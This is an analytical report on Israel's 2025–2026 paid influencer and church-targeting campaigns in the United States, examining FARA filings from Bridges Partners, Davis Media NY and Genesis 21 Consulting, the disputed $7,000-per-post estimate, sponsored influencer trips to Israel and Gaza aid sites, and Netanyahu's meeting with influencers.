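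This was to cost $450,000, with another $100,000 for doing the same at the firm's own events and other Christian gatherings. The $550,000 total is about a sixth of the budget. The firm called the campaign the largest of its kind in US history.

Geofenced advertising probably had not happened on anything like this scale by the end of March 2026. Show Faith by Works reported no payment for advertising. The closest candidate is $10,000 to National Media Agency, which the firm described only as a "contractor". The firm also left the box for advertising campaigns blank, but I would give this less weight, because it left the box for websites blank too, even though its own Bible study sends readers to videos on hearfromus.org. The missing payments are better evidence, and they fit the Foreign Ministry's denial that it ran geofencing operations. Havas or another contractor could still have bought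 such advertisements separately.

### How the churches responded

Many churches seem to have learned of the plan from journalists. Responsible Statecraft reported that pastors and congregations were apparently unaware of the geofencing, and that some had concerns about it. Shasta Scout reported that two Redding churches denied involvement. Neither report is surprising, since an advertiser can geofence a building without asking its owner. The firm's list, which has columns for attendance and denomination, also looks more like a copy of a directory than a record of conversations.

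The Dallas Express asked 20 Texas churches on the list whether the firm had approached them, and none had replied by the time it published. One national group said it still supported Israel but was not affiliated with the campaign. About 200 of the listed churches are in Texas, even though outreach there was an optional extra outside the basic $3.26 million budget.

Opponents of the campaign also used the list. In *search for your church*, Jones put the names into a searchable dashboard with contact details and offered readers a template email to send to the churches. Some congregations may have first heard of the plan that way.

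## The Esther Project and its paid influencers

Show Faith by Works treated paid influencers as a minor item and seems to have spent little or nothing on them, but they were Bridges Partners' entire job. Under the name Esther Project, the firm was to recruit 14 to 18 American influencers in the second half of 2025 and pay them to post in Israel's favour, on a budget of up to $900,000. It has not named any of them. The best-known figure about the project, $7,000 per post, is a researcher's estimate based on the budget, and nobody is known to have received that fee.

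### A new company with two owners

Bridges Partners (2025) filed its formation papers with the Justice Department on 26 September 2025. They include a Delaware certificate dated 3 June, so the company was formed in the month its budget for the Israeli work begins. Uri Steinberg and Yair Levi each own half. Their operating agreement is an unfinished template, with square brackets where the date, the tax status and the manager's name should be. This shows how new the firm was when it took on a $900,000 campaign, though it isn't improper.

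In *Short Form Registration Statement*, his individual form, Steinberg (2025) gave his occupation as marketing consultant and his client as the Israeli government "through Havas Media Group Germany". He described his services in one line, as helping to promote "cultural interchange" between Israel and the United States. He answered yes when asked whether they included political activity, and repeated the same line where a detailed description was required. The form does not mention that the firm was hiring influencers, which is disclosed in the order for an "Influencer Campaign" that the firm filed under FARA.

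Steinberg already knew the American evangelical world well, according to The American Conservative's *Israel Pays Evangelicals with Trump Ties to Create Pro-Israel Content*. He worked for Israel's Ministry of Tourism for a decade and was its commissioner for North America from 2014 to 2018. He then became a consultant who connected Israeli organisations with American ones, mostly religious. He is also a director of CityServe Israel, a branch of a Californian church charity. The magazine says Levi "appears to be" an Orthodox musician and former Israeli army captain of that name.

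The project's name has caused some confusion with Project Esther, a plan to fight antisemitism that the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, announced in October 2024. Critics accuse that plan of branding Israel's opponents as part of a terrorist support network. The Esther Project is a marketing campaign that a foreign government paid for. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Inside Israel's 'Esther Project'* reported that it was unclear whether the two were linked, but a Heritage spokesperson told Responsible Statecraft that there was "no connection", and no evidence has emerged to contradict that. Both names presumably refer to the biblical queen who saved the Jews of Persia.

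### What the firm was to deliver

The plan had a set-up stage, four rounds of posting and a final report. Five or six influencers would start in July, and three or four more would join in each later round, bringing the total to 14 to 18. The firm planned about 25 to 30 posts per round on Instagram, TikTok and other platforms. It also expected to match the Americans with "Israeli content partners" and to work with American marketing agencies as the project grew.

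The Jewish Telegraphic Agency published most of the payment schedule:

| Stage | Planned work | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| Set-up | Recruit influencers and develop the concept | $60,000 |
| First round | Five or six influencers start posting | $140,000 |
| Three later rounds | Three or four more influencers join each time | Up to $250,000 a month |
| Wrap-up, in November | Final work and reporting | $50,000 |

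If the total was $900,000, the three later rounds accounted for $650,000. That money had to cover influencers' fees, production and the agency's costs, but the order doesn't give a separate amount for each type of expense.

HonestReporting, a pro-Israel media watchdog, disputes that these commitments were firm. Its rebuttal, *Are pro-Israel influencers really being paid $7,000 per post?*, points out that each section of the order carries the words "No Contract" and concludes that the whole document is a proposal. That fairly describes the October round and the November wrap-up, which were still ahead when Bridges Partners registered in late September. But the firm had already received nearly $200,000, about the price of the set-up stage and first round together, and had started to pay people.

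### Where the figure of $7,000 comes from

Nick Cleveland-Stout, the Quincy researcher the Journal later quoted, made the estimate in *Israel is paying influencers $7,000 per post*, published in Responsible Statecraft a few days after the firm registered. He took the money budgeted from June to September and subtracted the costs the firm had reported up to 16 September, such as legal fees, bank charges, marketing and "other project services". That left $552,946, which he treated as the influencers' share.

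He then needed the number of posts. Three rounds of 25 to 30 posts, for July, August and September, make 75 to 90, so $552,946 works out to between about $6,143 and about $7,372 a post. The headline figure of $7,000 is a round number towards the top of that range.

The article doesn't give the sum he started from. It can hardly have been the full $900,000, because the firm would then have reported almost $350,000 in costs by mid-September. He more likely started from $600,000, the whole budget minus $50,000 for November and $250,000 for October. The reported costs would then be about $47,000, in line with the payments journalists later found in the filing.

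The subtraction is reasonable, but it doesn't isolate the influencers' fees. The $552,946 is the part of the budget that the firm had not reported spending on anything else. It still has to cover any filming, editing and management that the firm had not yet paid for. It probably also includes the owners' earnings, since Steinberg said on his form that his pay would be settled "after all project expenses have been paid".

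The $552,946 is also a planned sum. If the firm had received only the roughly $200,000 that the Jewish Telegraphic Agency reported, it could not yet have paid influencers close to that amount. At most, the estimate shows what the firm might have been able to pay per post if Havas had provided all the money on schedule.

*Can you get $7000 per propaganda post?*, in the Freelance, a London newsletter for freelance journalists, recalculated the pay per post across the whole campaign. Four rounds come to 100 to 120 posts. The November budget of $50,000 didn't mention influencers, so the newsletter guessed that the agency might be keeping that much every month. That would leave $600,000 over six months, or at most $6,000 a post. The newsletter expected production to use up at least half of that, and suspected that many of the numbers in the order were invented.

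The number of posts makes an even bigger difference to the average price. Responsible Statecraft, HonestReporting and The Freelance all read "25 to 30" as the whole group's output, while the Jewish Telegraphic Agency read it as a monthly target for each person. If influencers kept posting after they joined, 5 or 6 people would have been posting in July, 8 to 10 in August and 11 to 14 in September. At 25 to 30 posts per person each month, they would have made 600 to 900 posts by the end of September, and the average price would fall below $1,000.

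| Assumption | Money for posts | Number of posts | Average per post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Statecraft's estimate | $552,946 | 75–90 | $6,143–$7,372 |
| The same, with half the money going to production | $276,473 | 75–90 | $3,072–$3,686 |
| The Freelance's allowance for an agency fee, over the whole campaign | $600,000 | 100–120 | $5,000–$6,000 |
| The same, with half the money going to production | $300,000 | 100–120 | $2,500–$3,000 |
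| 25 to 30 posts a month from each person, July to September | $552,946 | 600–900 | $614–$922 |
| The same, with half the money going to production | $276,473 | 600–900 | $307–$461 |

HonestReporting quotes the line in the order as simply "Post volume: approx. 25–30", which reads more naturally as a group total. That reading also fits the first round, since five or six people making five posts each would produce 25 to 30. It fits the last round less well, because the firm was supposed to have 14 to 18 influencers by then, and they would have made only about two posts each. Whoever drew up the plan may simply have copied the number from one round to the next.

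On the group reading, an average of roughly $2,500 to $6,000 seems more realistic than $7,000, because the agency and production work also had to be paid for. But none of these figures is a rate that the firm agreed with anyone. Influencers' fees usually depend on audience size, so even a correct average might not match what any one of them received.

HonestReporting is therefore right that the filing doesn't prove a payment of $7,000 per post, and that contracts, invoices naming individual creators, or bank records would settle the matter. Its claim that the campaign is "transparent" is less convincing, because the public can see the budget but not who was to receive it or which posts it paid for.

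Cleveland-Stout's first article said influencers were "likely" being paid around $7,000, but its headline omitted "likely". Three days later, Responsible Statecraft's *Who are the 'influencers' Israel is paying $7k per post?* stated without qualification that Israel was paying a cohort of 14 to 18 people around that much. Many later accounts repeat the number without explaining how Cleveland-Stout reached it.

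### Whom the firm had paid by mid-September

Bridges Partners had to report its early spending when it registered, and two news outlets examined the payments. The American Conservative focused on American recipients. Haaretz identified two Israeli recipients, according to the online encyclopedia article *Esther Project*.

| Recipient | Who they are | Recorded purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nadav Shtrauchler | Communications consultant who had worked with Netanyahu | Not reported | $15,000 |
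| Pnina Rezidor | Israeli digital marketing strategist | Probably "Project Services" | $10,000 |
| Matt Brown Group | Minnesota company that manages content for the evangelist Matt Brown | Consulting | $7,880 |
| Mark Forrester | Apparently the communications chief of the Assemblies of God, a Pentecostal denomination | Consulting | $2,000 |
| Candor Marketing | Social media agency in South Carolina | "Pre-payment for future content generation" | $2,000 |
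| Pillsbury Winthrop Shaw Pittman | Law firm | Legal services | Not reported |

The known amounts total $36,880. American recipients other than the lawyers received $11,880 of this, or little more than 1% of the planned budget.

None of these payments was for a social media post. The closest was the $2,000 to Candor, an advance for content the agency had yet to make. The American Conservative's headline about Israel paying evangelicals "to Create Pro-Israel Content" fits the Candor payment but not the money for Brown's company or Forrester, but the article itself acknowledges that the purpose of Brown's consulting fee is unclear and that nobody had yet identified an influencer whom the project had paid.

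Brown is the only recipient with a large following, about a million people on Facebook. His "consulting" could have meant advising the firm, helping it find other influencers or preparing to post himself. He had spoken up for Israel in 2020 and 2024, before Bridges Partners existed, so a pro-Israel post from him would not by itself be evidence that he was paid for it.

The timing of the payments suggests that the project was running late. The plan called for 11 to 14 influencers to be at work by September, with the first posting from July. Yet on 2 September the firm was still paying consultants, and the only content in its records was planned for later. But influencers may have been due payment after they posted, or another company may have paid them, since the plan allowed for partnerships with American agencies. The September list can't show how the campaign turned out, because payments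 after mid-September belong in the firm's later six-monthly statements.

The list suggests that the firm turned first to people in a network that Steinberg had built over years in tourism and church work. Forrester had written for Brown's website and called him a good friend. Steinberg had tagged Forrester in a 2020 post about Israel Campus, a series of online classes from Israel for Christians. Candor's owners, an evangelical couple whom The American Conservative doesn't name, had taken part in the Israel Collective, a programme of the lobby group Christians United for Israel. Brown had travelled to Israel with the same programme, and one of its coordinators had once worked for Steinberg.

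The American Conservative also connects the payments to Donald Trump's circle and to Brad Parscale, but these links are much weaker. Brown had written a column for a Christian magazine owned by Salem Media, which made Parscale its chief strategy officer in 2025. Steinberg's charity belongs to a group that has worked with Ivanka Trump. Neither fact shows that Parscale or the Trump family was involved in the Esther Project.

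The magazine expected most of the influencers to be American evangelicals. That is a sensible guess given the consultants, though their religion is only indirect evidence of whom the firm recruited. Matthew Taylor, a religious scholar the magazine interviewed, said focusing on evangelicals would make sense for Israel because Christian Zionists, who support Israel for religious reasons, far outnumber American Jews.

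Few of the people involved have commented. Brown, Forrester and Steinberg did not answer The American Conservative's emails, and Candor did not reply to its messages. Steinberg also did not respond to Responsible Statecraft, and Havas ignored several requests from the magazine for the influencers' names and earnings. Bridges Partners and the Israeli government did not immediately reply to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency.

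### The $4,500 payment to Stefanie and Caleb Rouse's company

Stefanie and Caleb Rouse's company received $4,500 for "strategic marketing promotion", the Journal reported in July 2026. According to Ynet's account of the Journal's findings, "an Israeli contractor" made the payment in 2025. The Rouses are evangelical influencers, a couple who give relationship advice. Their biography on AbeBooks' *Caleb Rouse MEd* page describes them as mentors and digital creators who offer courses to single people and couples and speak to followers on several platforms. They did not respond to the Journal.

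"Strategic marketing promotion" could mean sponsored posts, but it could equally mean advice, advertising or help in reaching other Christian creators. This evidence therefore does not show that the Rouses were paid to post for Israel. The sum also cannot be used to test the $7,000 estimate, because nobody has shown whether it bought any posts, or how many.

The published reports do not show which contractor made the payment. "Israeli contractor" could mean a firm with Israeli owners or any firm that worked for Israel. Bridges Partners fits both meanings, and its early payments went to evangelicals. But none of the amounts reported from its September filing is $4,500, so if it paid the Rouses' company, it probably did so later in the year.

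At least two other contractors are possible. One is Genesis 21 Consulting, which Israel hired in August 2025 for work that included "influencer outreach", according to Cleveland-Stout's *Groups demand Israeli influencers register as foreign agents*, an article about the complaint over Bridges Partners. The other is Show Faith by Works, which also wanted to reach evangelicals through influencers. Show Faith by Works reported a payment of exactly $4,500, but it went to Emily Hemingway, a manager at the firm, for staffing and has no apparent connection with the Rouses.

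Candor Marketing's owners, also an evangelical couple, could be confused with the Rouses. Neither The American Conservative nor Ynet links the two couples, and the two payments differ in amount and stated purpose.

The Foreign Ministry's denial to Haaretz, as Cleveland-Stout quotes it, covers only an agreement with "the company Show Faith" and doesn't mention Bridges Partners or any other contractor.

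### People whom readers wrongly linked to the project

The Jewish Telegraphic Agency's article on the Esther Project also described Netanyahu's meeting with influencers in New York. Because the project's paid influencers had not been named, some readers assumed that the people at the meeting were among them. After several of the guests complained, the agency edited the article, removed a photograph of the meeting and added a note explaining that it had not meant to imply that the guests had any connection to the project or had received any money.

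*Esther Project* reports that one of the guests, the lifestyle influencer Lizzy Savetsky, has denied that Israel paid her. Her attendance at the meeting is not evidence that it did. None of the guests the agency named is among the recipients journalists found in Bridges Partners' September filing.

Eitan Fischberger, who posted videos from the Kerem Shalom crossing between Israel and Gaza, faced similar suspicion. He told the Columbia Journalism Review that neither Israel nor Bridges Partners had paid him to go there, and joked that he had lost money on petrol. He also defended the practice, writing that every country uses influencers to try to influence the United States.

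## Yoav Davis, Jews of NY and contracts to manage influencers

Yoav Davis is listed by name on the public register, unlike Bridges Partners' influencers, whose names the firm has kept private. Davis founded Jews of NY, an Instagram page with about 193,000 followers, and runs the marketing company Davis Media NY. Israel may have paid him to post on his own page, to find and supervise other people who post, or both. His filings describe the supervision in some detail but contain very little about his own posts.

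Most of the contractors discussed so far were trying to reach churchgoers or young conservatives. According to Ynet's summary, the Journal presented Davis's work as part of an effort aimed at the American left. Neither of his contracts specifies an audience.

### Two contracts from early 2024

Davis Media NY (2025) gave the Justice Department founding papers from December 2017, so Davis did not set up the company for the Israeli work, though the owners of several other contractors seem to have set theirs up for that purpose. Both of its known agreements for the Foreign Ministry date from early 2024, before Israel created Project 545 and more than two years before the Journal's report.

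The earlier agreement was for a campaign called Swords of Iron, after Israel's official name for the war that began in October 2023. Havas's German arm placed the order on behalf of Lapam, the state's advertising agency. Davis Media NY was to receive $8,000 for 16 to 31 January 2024. Havas used a standard form for buying advertising and booked the fee under influencer costs. The only description of the work on the form is "consulting; Social Media Promotion", so the fee could have covered advice, promotion on Davis's own page or both.

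The later agreement, with the Tel Aviv company L.D.R.S Group, is much more specific. In the copy published by the U.S. Department of Justice (2025), Davis Media agreed to manage up to ten "talents", the trade term for influencers and performers. It had to assign one employee to the project, help negotiate with the talents, communicate with them daily and join weekly calls with the "Moovers influencer management team". The contract does not identify Moovers. The Journal evidently took the phrase "influencer management team" from this contract.

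Davis Media also had to ensure that the talents delivered or shared five pieces of content a week. It isn't clear whether that meant five in total or five each, so a full group of ten might have produced from 5 to 50 pieces a week. Some could have been reposts, since sharing also counted.

| | Agreement through Havas | Agreement through L.D.R.S Group |
|---|---|---|
| Date given | 16 January 2024 | 25 February 2024 |
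| Davis's description | "Hostage awareness campaign" | "Hostage and humanitarian awareness" |
| Work | Consulting and social media promotion | Managing up to ten influencers |
| Pay | $8,000 for 16–31 January 2024 | $10,000 a month, plus 15% of the influencers' contract costs |
| Influencers named | None | None |
| Posts listed | None | None |

### Managing influencers and being paid to post

Under the L.D.R.S Group contract, Davis Media would have earned its $10,000 a month even if Jews of NY had posted nothing about Israel. A manager is paid for contacts and organisation and may never appear in the content, whereas an influencer is paid for access to an audience, through posts that anyone can see even if they don't mention the payment.

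The 15% commission gave the company a reason to sign more influencers, and more expensive ones. An influencer with a $5,000 contract would have earned it $750. L.D.R.S Group also promised not to work with anyone Davis had signed for the project unless it kept using him on the same terms. This suggests L.D.R.S Group was paying for his contacts as much as for his time.

The Quincy Institute groups Davis with "other influencers being paid by Israel". That fairly describes his role in the Havas order, which Havas filed under influencer costs, but not in the L.D.R.S Group contract, under which Davis manages the influencers.

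The identities of those people are unknown. The contract has no list of candidates, and its confidentiality clause specifically covers information about talent. The contract also doesn't show how many of the ten places Davis filled, whom he approached or whether anyone turned him down. It is still good evidence that someone working for Israel wanted to hire influencers in early 2024.

### Where the $161,500 comes from

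Quincy reports that Israel paid Davis $161,500 as part of the Swords of Iron campaign. It doesn't cite a document for the total, and neither of the two contract exhibits includes it. The most likely source is the company's registration statement, which has a section for money received before registration.

The $8,000 for late January is about 5% of the $161,500 total. Havas labelled it a "partial calculation", so other payments probably came before or after it. At $8,000 a fortnight, the total would pay for about ten months' work.

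The $161,500 total may instead combine the two agreements, although Quincy attributes all of it to Swords of Iron. Subtracting the $8,000 leaves $153,500, enough for a little over 15 months of the L.D.R.S Group fee, or fewer if Davis Media also earned commission. The company may also have passed some of the money on to influencers, in which case Davis kept less than the total. Because of these uncertainties, dividing $161,500 by the number of posts on Jews of NY would not give a meaningful price per post.

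### Registration came long after the work

Davis signed all the forms on 12 October 2025. By the dates he gave, this was almost 21 months after the Havas agreement and more than 19 months after the one with L.D.R.S Group. FARA requires agents to register within ten days of becoming agents, and before they start work, so Davis appears to have registered very late.

The exhibits include no explanation for the delay. Davis registered about two weeks after Bridges Partners and Show Faith by Works, so Havas or a lawyer may have been telling contractors to complete their paperwork, but this is a guess.

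Some of his answers are also hard to reconcile with the contracts attached to them. Each exhibit asks whether the company had done any registrable work for the client before registering, and whether it had received any money since 60 days before the duty to register arose. Davis appears to have ticked "No" to both questions on both exhibits. If the duty arose in January 2024, these answers are odd, given an order for $8,000 of work that month. He may have thought the questions were about the weeks before October 2025, and meant only that he had done no recent work and received no recent money.

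He also seems to have answered that the Havas campaign involved political activity and that the L.D.R.S Group work did not, though he described the two in nearly the same words. Davis may have filled in the forms carelessly, and they are a poor basis for firm conclusions about what he did.

The Justice Department's index lists six documents for Davis Media, all dated 12 October 2025. None is a supplemental statement, the first of which would normally have been due in the spring of 2026. The company may have filed late, or the index may be out of date. Without that statement, there is no public account of what the company earned or spent after it registered.

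### What Jews of NY posted in the paid fortnight

Quincy reviewed the page's posts from 16 to 31 January 2024. Several videos called on Hamas to release all the hostages it took in October 2023, or were part of a campaign to raise awareness of the massacres. On 27 January the page posted a video in which another influencer, Daniel Ryan Spaulding, walks around the United Nations and says "a radical Islamist Nazi death cult has brainwashed the world".

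Davis told the Justice Department that the Havas work was a hostage awareness campaign, and his page, Jews of NY, ran hostage videos in the same two weeks. If he was paid to promote anything there, these videos are the obvious candidates.

But the page had good reasons to post them anyway. Hamas was still holding many hostages in January 2024, and a Jewish page in New York was unlikely to ignore that. The Spaulding video came out on International Holocaust Remembrance Day with a caption about the Holocaust. Quincy's link to the video leads to Spaulding's own account, so Jews of NY may have shared his video or published it jointly with him.

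A comparison with the weeks before and after would be more informative. If the page had posted far more about the hostages from 16 to 31 January than at other times, the case that Israel paid for posts would be much stronger. Quincy doesn't report such a comparison, and it acknowledges that the contract doesn't specify which posts Israel sponsored.

Havas probably knows more, because its order required Davis Media to send monthly invoices with placement and performance figures listed separately. If Davis Media did so and the fee covered posts, an invoice might identify them, but none is attached to the exhibit. The order is dated 29 February 2024, four weeks after the fortnight ended, so it isn't a set of instructions about what to post.

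There is also no evidence that Spaulding was one of the talents Davis managed. His video appeared almost a month before the L.D.R.S Group contract began, and neither exhibit mentions him.

### The Jerusalem Pride video

The Journal's more recent example is a video from June 2026, when Davis visited the Jerusalem Pride parade. According to Ynet, he cheerfully told the camera that Israel was undoubtedly the safest place in the Middle East for LGBTQ people. Davis does not disclose whether Israel paid for his posts or his travel, and he did not respond to the Journal's requests for comment.

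The known contracts don't show whether anyone paid for his trip or video. The Havas order covered two weeks in 2024. The L.D.R.S Group contract has no fixed end date and was to run until the talents had finished their work, so it could in theory still have been in force in 2026, but it is about managing other people and doesn't mention travel. He could have gone at his own expense, or as the guest of an organisation with no connection to the Foreign Ministry.

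Davis's silence, like that of Curry's representative, leaves the matter open. But Davis, unlike Curry, has registered as Israel's agent, so it is more reasonable to expect him to say which of his posts are part of that work, whether or not the law required him to label them.

### Genesis 21 Consulting

Genesis 21 Consulting's brief also included influencer outreach. Quincy describes the firm as hired in August 2025, but in an exhibit filed that month, the firm reported only "verbal discussions" with the Foreign Ministry and the government's advertising bureau (U.S. Department of Justice, 2025). It expected to sign a contract soon, initially for one year, that would cover a fee and expenses. The key terms, including the size of the fee, were still undecided.

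Yitzhak Tzahi Daboush, an Israeli citizen based in Shoham, central Israel, owns all of Genesis 21 Consulting. The firm's *Certificate of Formation of Limited Liability Company* (2025) is dated 21 May, less than three months before the firm registered. Its American address is care of a law office in Spring Valley, New York. Unlike Davis's exhibits, its forms name no intermediary between the firm and the Israeli government.

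Daboush registered on 11 August 2025, the same date he gave for the oral understanding. He said the firm had not yet received or spent any money for the work, or distributed any material, so he seems to have registered before starting, as the law requires.

Genesis 21 Consulting's *Registration Statement* (2025) lists "influencer outreach" alongside strategic communications and content creation, all "aimed at improving Israel's public image". It doesn't name any influencers or indicate how many the firm hoped to reach, on which platforms or for what pay. The only person listed as helping to prepare or distribute material is Daboush, who planned to use emails, press releases and advertising campaigns, and to send material to public officials, legislators, government agencies, and educational and nationality groups.

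The form offers only a fixed set of boxes, none of them for influencers, which may explain why that audience sounds more like the target of a lobbying or press operation than of a social media campaign. More strangely, Daboush appears to have answered "No" when asked whether the work would include political activity, although a campaign to improve Israel's image among legislators would seem to fit FARA's broad definition.

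The lack of names is partly due to how FARA works. Genesis 21 had only talked to its client, so it had no written pitch to file, unlike Show Faith by Works, and a short summary of the talks was enough. Daboush's filings would look the same whether he had a long list of influencers in mind or none.

They also don't show whether Genesis 21 paid the $4,500 to the Rouses' company. If it paid after registering, a supplemental statement should list the payment.

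## Free trips to Israel and meetings with Netanyahu

We know of far more influencers who took a free trip to Israel than who took a fee. Their hosts gave them in-kind support, meaning flights, hotels, meals or access to people and places instead of money. At least one was an actor, James Maslow, who belonged to the band at the centre of the Nickelodeon series *Big Time Rush* and has more than 2 million Instagram followers. The Quincy Institute found in the Foreign Ministry's spending reports that the ministry paid more than $52,000 in 2025 for "the delegation of American influencer James Maslow". Maslow is much less famous than Chris Pratt, but the ministry did spend money on him. After the trip he defended Israel's June 2025 war with Iran, but he might have done so anyway, since Quincy describes him as an outspoken defender of Israel.

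### The Israel365 tour

The best-documented trip took place in August 2025, when 15 young influencers from Donald Trump's Make America Great Again (MAGA) movement toured Israel. The Foreign Ministry had explained its aim in a July procurement document, writing that it was "vital for Israel" that the movement adopt a pro-Israel stance and that positive views of Israel were declining in every age group. The ministry wanted 16 influencers under 30, with hundreds of thousands or millions of followers. In a hostile commentary for Consortium News, Joe Lauria quotes a ministry source who told Haaretz that such influencers' messages "are more effective than if they came directly from the ministry".

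The ministry gave the contract, without competing bids, to Israel365, an Orthodox Jewish group that seeks closer ties with Christians and calls the two-state solution a "delusion". But the trip had begun as a private plan. Rabbi Pesach Wolicki, who runs the group's advocacy arm, said in Jewish Insider's *A trip to Israel becomes a wake-up call for MAGA influencers* (2025) that he met managers of MAGA influencers in December 2024, at a conference of the conservative youth organisation Turning Point USA. They agreed to recruit the guests while Israel365 found the money.

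Israel365's registration page, *America First Influencer Trip to Israel*, had a deadline of 22 May, almost eight weeks before the date on the ministry's document. It lists the company B&B Digital Media as joint organiser. Wolicki declined to name the people he met at the conference, but they may have worked for B&B.

Published figures for the contract are $86,000, $93,000 and $70,000. The first two are almost certainly the same sum converted at different exchange rates. L'Orient Today's *Israel bets on MAGA influencers to win over US youth* gives it as 290,000 shekels, or about $86,000 at the time. The shekel then rose against the dollar. Quincy's 2026 paper values a budget of 2.35 billion shekels at $750 million, a rate that makes 290,000 shekels about $93,000. The $70,000 figure comes from a ministry memo described in Axios' *Israel courts MAGA influencers amid Gaza backlash* (2025). It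 may exclude Israel's 18% value added tax, without which $86,000 would be about $73,000, but this is a guess.

The ministry's $86,000 works out to about $5,700 for each of the 15 guests, for a trip of up to ten days. Each place probably cost more, because the ministry provided only some of the funding. Israel365 covered hotels, transport, meals, activities and armed security, and collected guests' passport details to book them on a flight. Neither Axios nor Jewish Insider reported that the guests were also paid.

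The group went to the Western Wall, the West Bank, the Golan Heights, the Syrian border and the sites of the 7 October attacks. They met US ambassador Mike Huckabee, Israeli diaspora affairs minister Amichai Chikli and Khaled Abu Toameh, a journalist who used to cover Palestinian affairs for The Jerusalem Post. Near the end, Israel365 held a barbecue at an army base with soldiers who had fought in Gaza. Wolicki told Jewish Insider that he had looked for people with first-person stories who could "tell Israel's story" and encouraged them to spend the whole day with the group. The published itineraries include no Palestinian officials and no Israeli critics of the war, though the guests may have met some during the trip.

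Jewish Insider names six of the guests: Jayne Zirkle, Xaviaer DuRousseau, Cam Higby, Fabian Garcia, Lance Johnston and Avery Daye. Some had much smaller audiences than the ministry had asked for. Zirkle had almost 52,000 followers on X, and Garcia had about 27,000 on Instagram and 36,000 on TikTok. DuRousseau had about a million across three platforms, but he already called himself a Zionist activist. During the trip, guests posted views of the Sea of Galilee, Christian holy sites and memorials to victims of terrorism. Garcia told Axios that the only way to give an unbiased opinion was to see things for yourself.

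Johnston described the clearest change of mind. He told Jewish Insider he had been "pretty anti-Israel", meaning he didn't want to send it a lot of money to fight wars. People in America had also told him Israeli soldiers might beat him up for being a Christian. He wore his crosses to the barbecue, nobody mentioned them, and he decided the soldiers "were just kind of like homies". He said he was now "fine with sending them weapons".

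This is roughly the result the ministry wanted, from someone whose earlier view was common among young MAGA supporters. But Johnston was speaking just after the trip, so the interview doesn't show whether the change lasted. He had also been open to persuasion from the start. Higby, a close friend, had put him in touch with the organisers the previous December, and he had told them he would love to visit. He then helped invite others.

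Zirkle had worked for three and a half years on *War Room*, the podcast of the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon. Wolicki said that Bannon fired her because the Foreign Ministry had funded the trip. Axios' source said only that the podcast had parted ways with her over the trip, and Bannon's spokesperson did not respond to Jewish Insider. Zirkle said she was proud to have gone. Other guests faced anger from their followers, and Wolicki said they talked about it throughout the tour.

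### Content creators at Gaza's aid sites

Israel could also offer influencers entry to Gaza, from which it had barred foreign reporters except on army-escorted visits. In July 2025, an army spokesperson emailed an invitation to Eitan Fischberger, who later denied that anyone had paid him. *Israel's Influencer Insiders* (2025), an article in the Columbia Journalism Review, describes the visit. Officers gave him a helmet and a flak jacket and drove him a few minutes past the Kerem Shalom crossing to a lot full of flour, rice and cooking oil. The army's chief spokesman, Effie Defrin, blamed the United Nations for failing to distribute the food. He also told the visitors that the army would have to clear anything they posted, in case they had filmed something that endangered its operations.

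Fischberger climbed onto the pallets to film what he said were 600 truckloads of supplies, and posted the video as "View from the top of Mt. Aid in Gaza". He then wrote an opinion article for the Wall Street Journal condemning the aid organisations. He told readers that he had embedded with the army, but not that the army had invited him and other content creators.

In August, the Diaspora Affairs Ministry, which is separate from the Foreign Ministry, arranged a visit for ten American and Israeli influencers. Its stated purpose was to counter what it called Hamas's "hunger campaign". DuRousseau was among them and seems to have gone almost straight from the Israel365 tour. Daily Alert's *Israel Brings Social Media Influencers to Gaza Aid Sites* (2025) also lists the Miami lawyer Brooke Goldstein, the American Jeremy Abramson, the Israelis Shiraz Shukrun and David Mayofis, and Marwan Jaber,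 a 16-year-old Druze Israeli with 250,000 Instagram followers. The New Arab's *Israel sends influencers to Gaza distribution sites* (2025), which is strongly critical of Israel, says the ministry paid for the visit but doesn't give the amount.

The headline refers to sites run by the Gaza Humanitarian Foundation (GHF), a US-backed organisation that handed out food in areas under Israeli military control. At least some of the filming took place elsewhere. L'Indipendente's *Israele fa entrare a Gaza gli influencer per diffondere fake news* (2025), an equally critical Italian report, describes one of the ten showing piles of aid on the Palestinian side of the Kerem Shalom crossing.

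DuRousseau wrote that the base had enough food to feed everyone in Gaza for at least a week, and that the UN and Hamas "refuse to distribute the food efficiently". Goldstein wrote that she had watched more than 13,000 people receive food. Jaber posted a video saying he had shouted at UN staff to be ashamed of themselves.

Critics mostly accepted that the food was there but disputed the explanation for why it wasn't moving. Michigan Public's *In Gaza, more Palestinians are killed while waiting for food aid* (2025) reported that Philippe Lazzarini, who headed the UN agency for Palestinian refugees, had called that month for the political will to open the road crossings. Israel had banned his agency, so he was hardly neutral, but Israel's public broadcaster, Kan, also reported that Israel had left truckloads of parcels in the sun for weeks until they spoiled. Goldstein's account of an orderly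 distribution also left out the danger of getting there. The UN had found that Israeli forces had killed more than a thousand Gazans trying to collect supplies.

A visitor to the crossing could see the pallets there, but not who was delaying the trucks or what people were eating a few miles away. The UN announced a famine in Gaza on 22 August, within days of the visit, according to ARIJ's *Manipulated Images and Denial of Starvation in Gaza*. DuRousseau accepted that many Palestinians were starving and argued only that Israel was not the cause.

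The Diaspora Affairs Ministry claimed that its trips drew more than 15 million views within a few days. Some visits included reporters as well as influencers. Al-Khamisa, a Gaza news site, cites a Le Monde report that the army also took international media on restricted tours near Kerem Shalom and that Noa Cochva, a former Miss Israel, took part in the publicity.

### Netanyahu and "our influencers"

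Netanyahu met a group of pro-Israel American influencers at the Israeli consulate in New York on 26 September 2025, after his speech to the UN General Assembly. Debra Lea, a conservative who often appears on Fox News, posted a video of the meeting, and the Israeli government released a photograph. Prospect Journal's *Influencers for Israel* also names Miriam Ezagui, an Orthodox nurse with more than 2.3 million TikTok followers, as an attendee. Shay Szabo and Lizzy Savetsky attended too.

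Netanyahu told his guests that "weapons change over time" and that the most important ones were now on social media. He hoped that TikTok's sale to a group including Oracle's Larry Ellison would go through, according to Jewish Insider's *TikTok sale could be ‘consequential’ for Israel, Jews, Netanyahu tells influencers* (2025). He also urged cooperation with X's owner, Elon Musk.

Netanyahu's best-known remark came when a guest asked how Israel could win back support. "We have to fight back," he said. "How do we fight back? Our influencers." JTA quoted this four days later in its report on the Esther Project, and many people took it as a reference to the influencers Israel was paying. But Netanyahu did not mention payment. He then said the questioner "should also talk to them if you have a chance, to that community". That is odd advice to give a room full of influencers, so he may have had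 other people in mind, or he may have been speaking loosely.

Quincy says it is unclear whether the attendees were the people Bridges Partners was paying, and none of the firm's known payments went to a named attendee.

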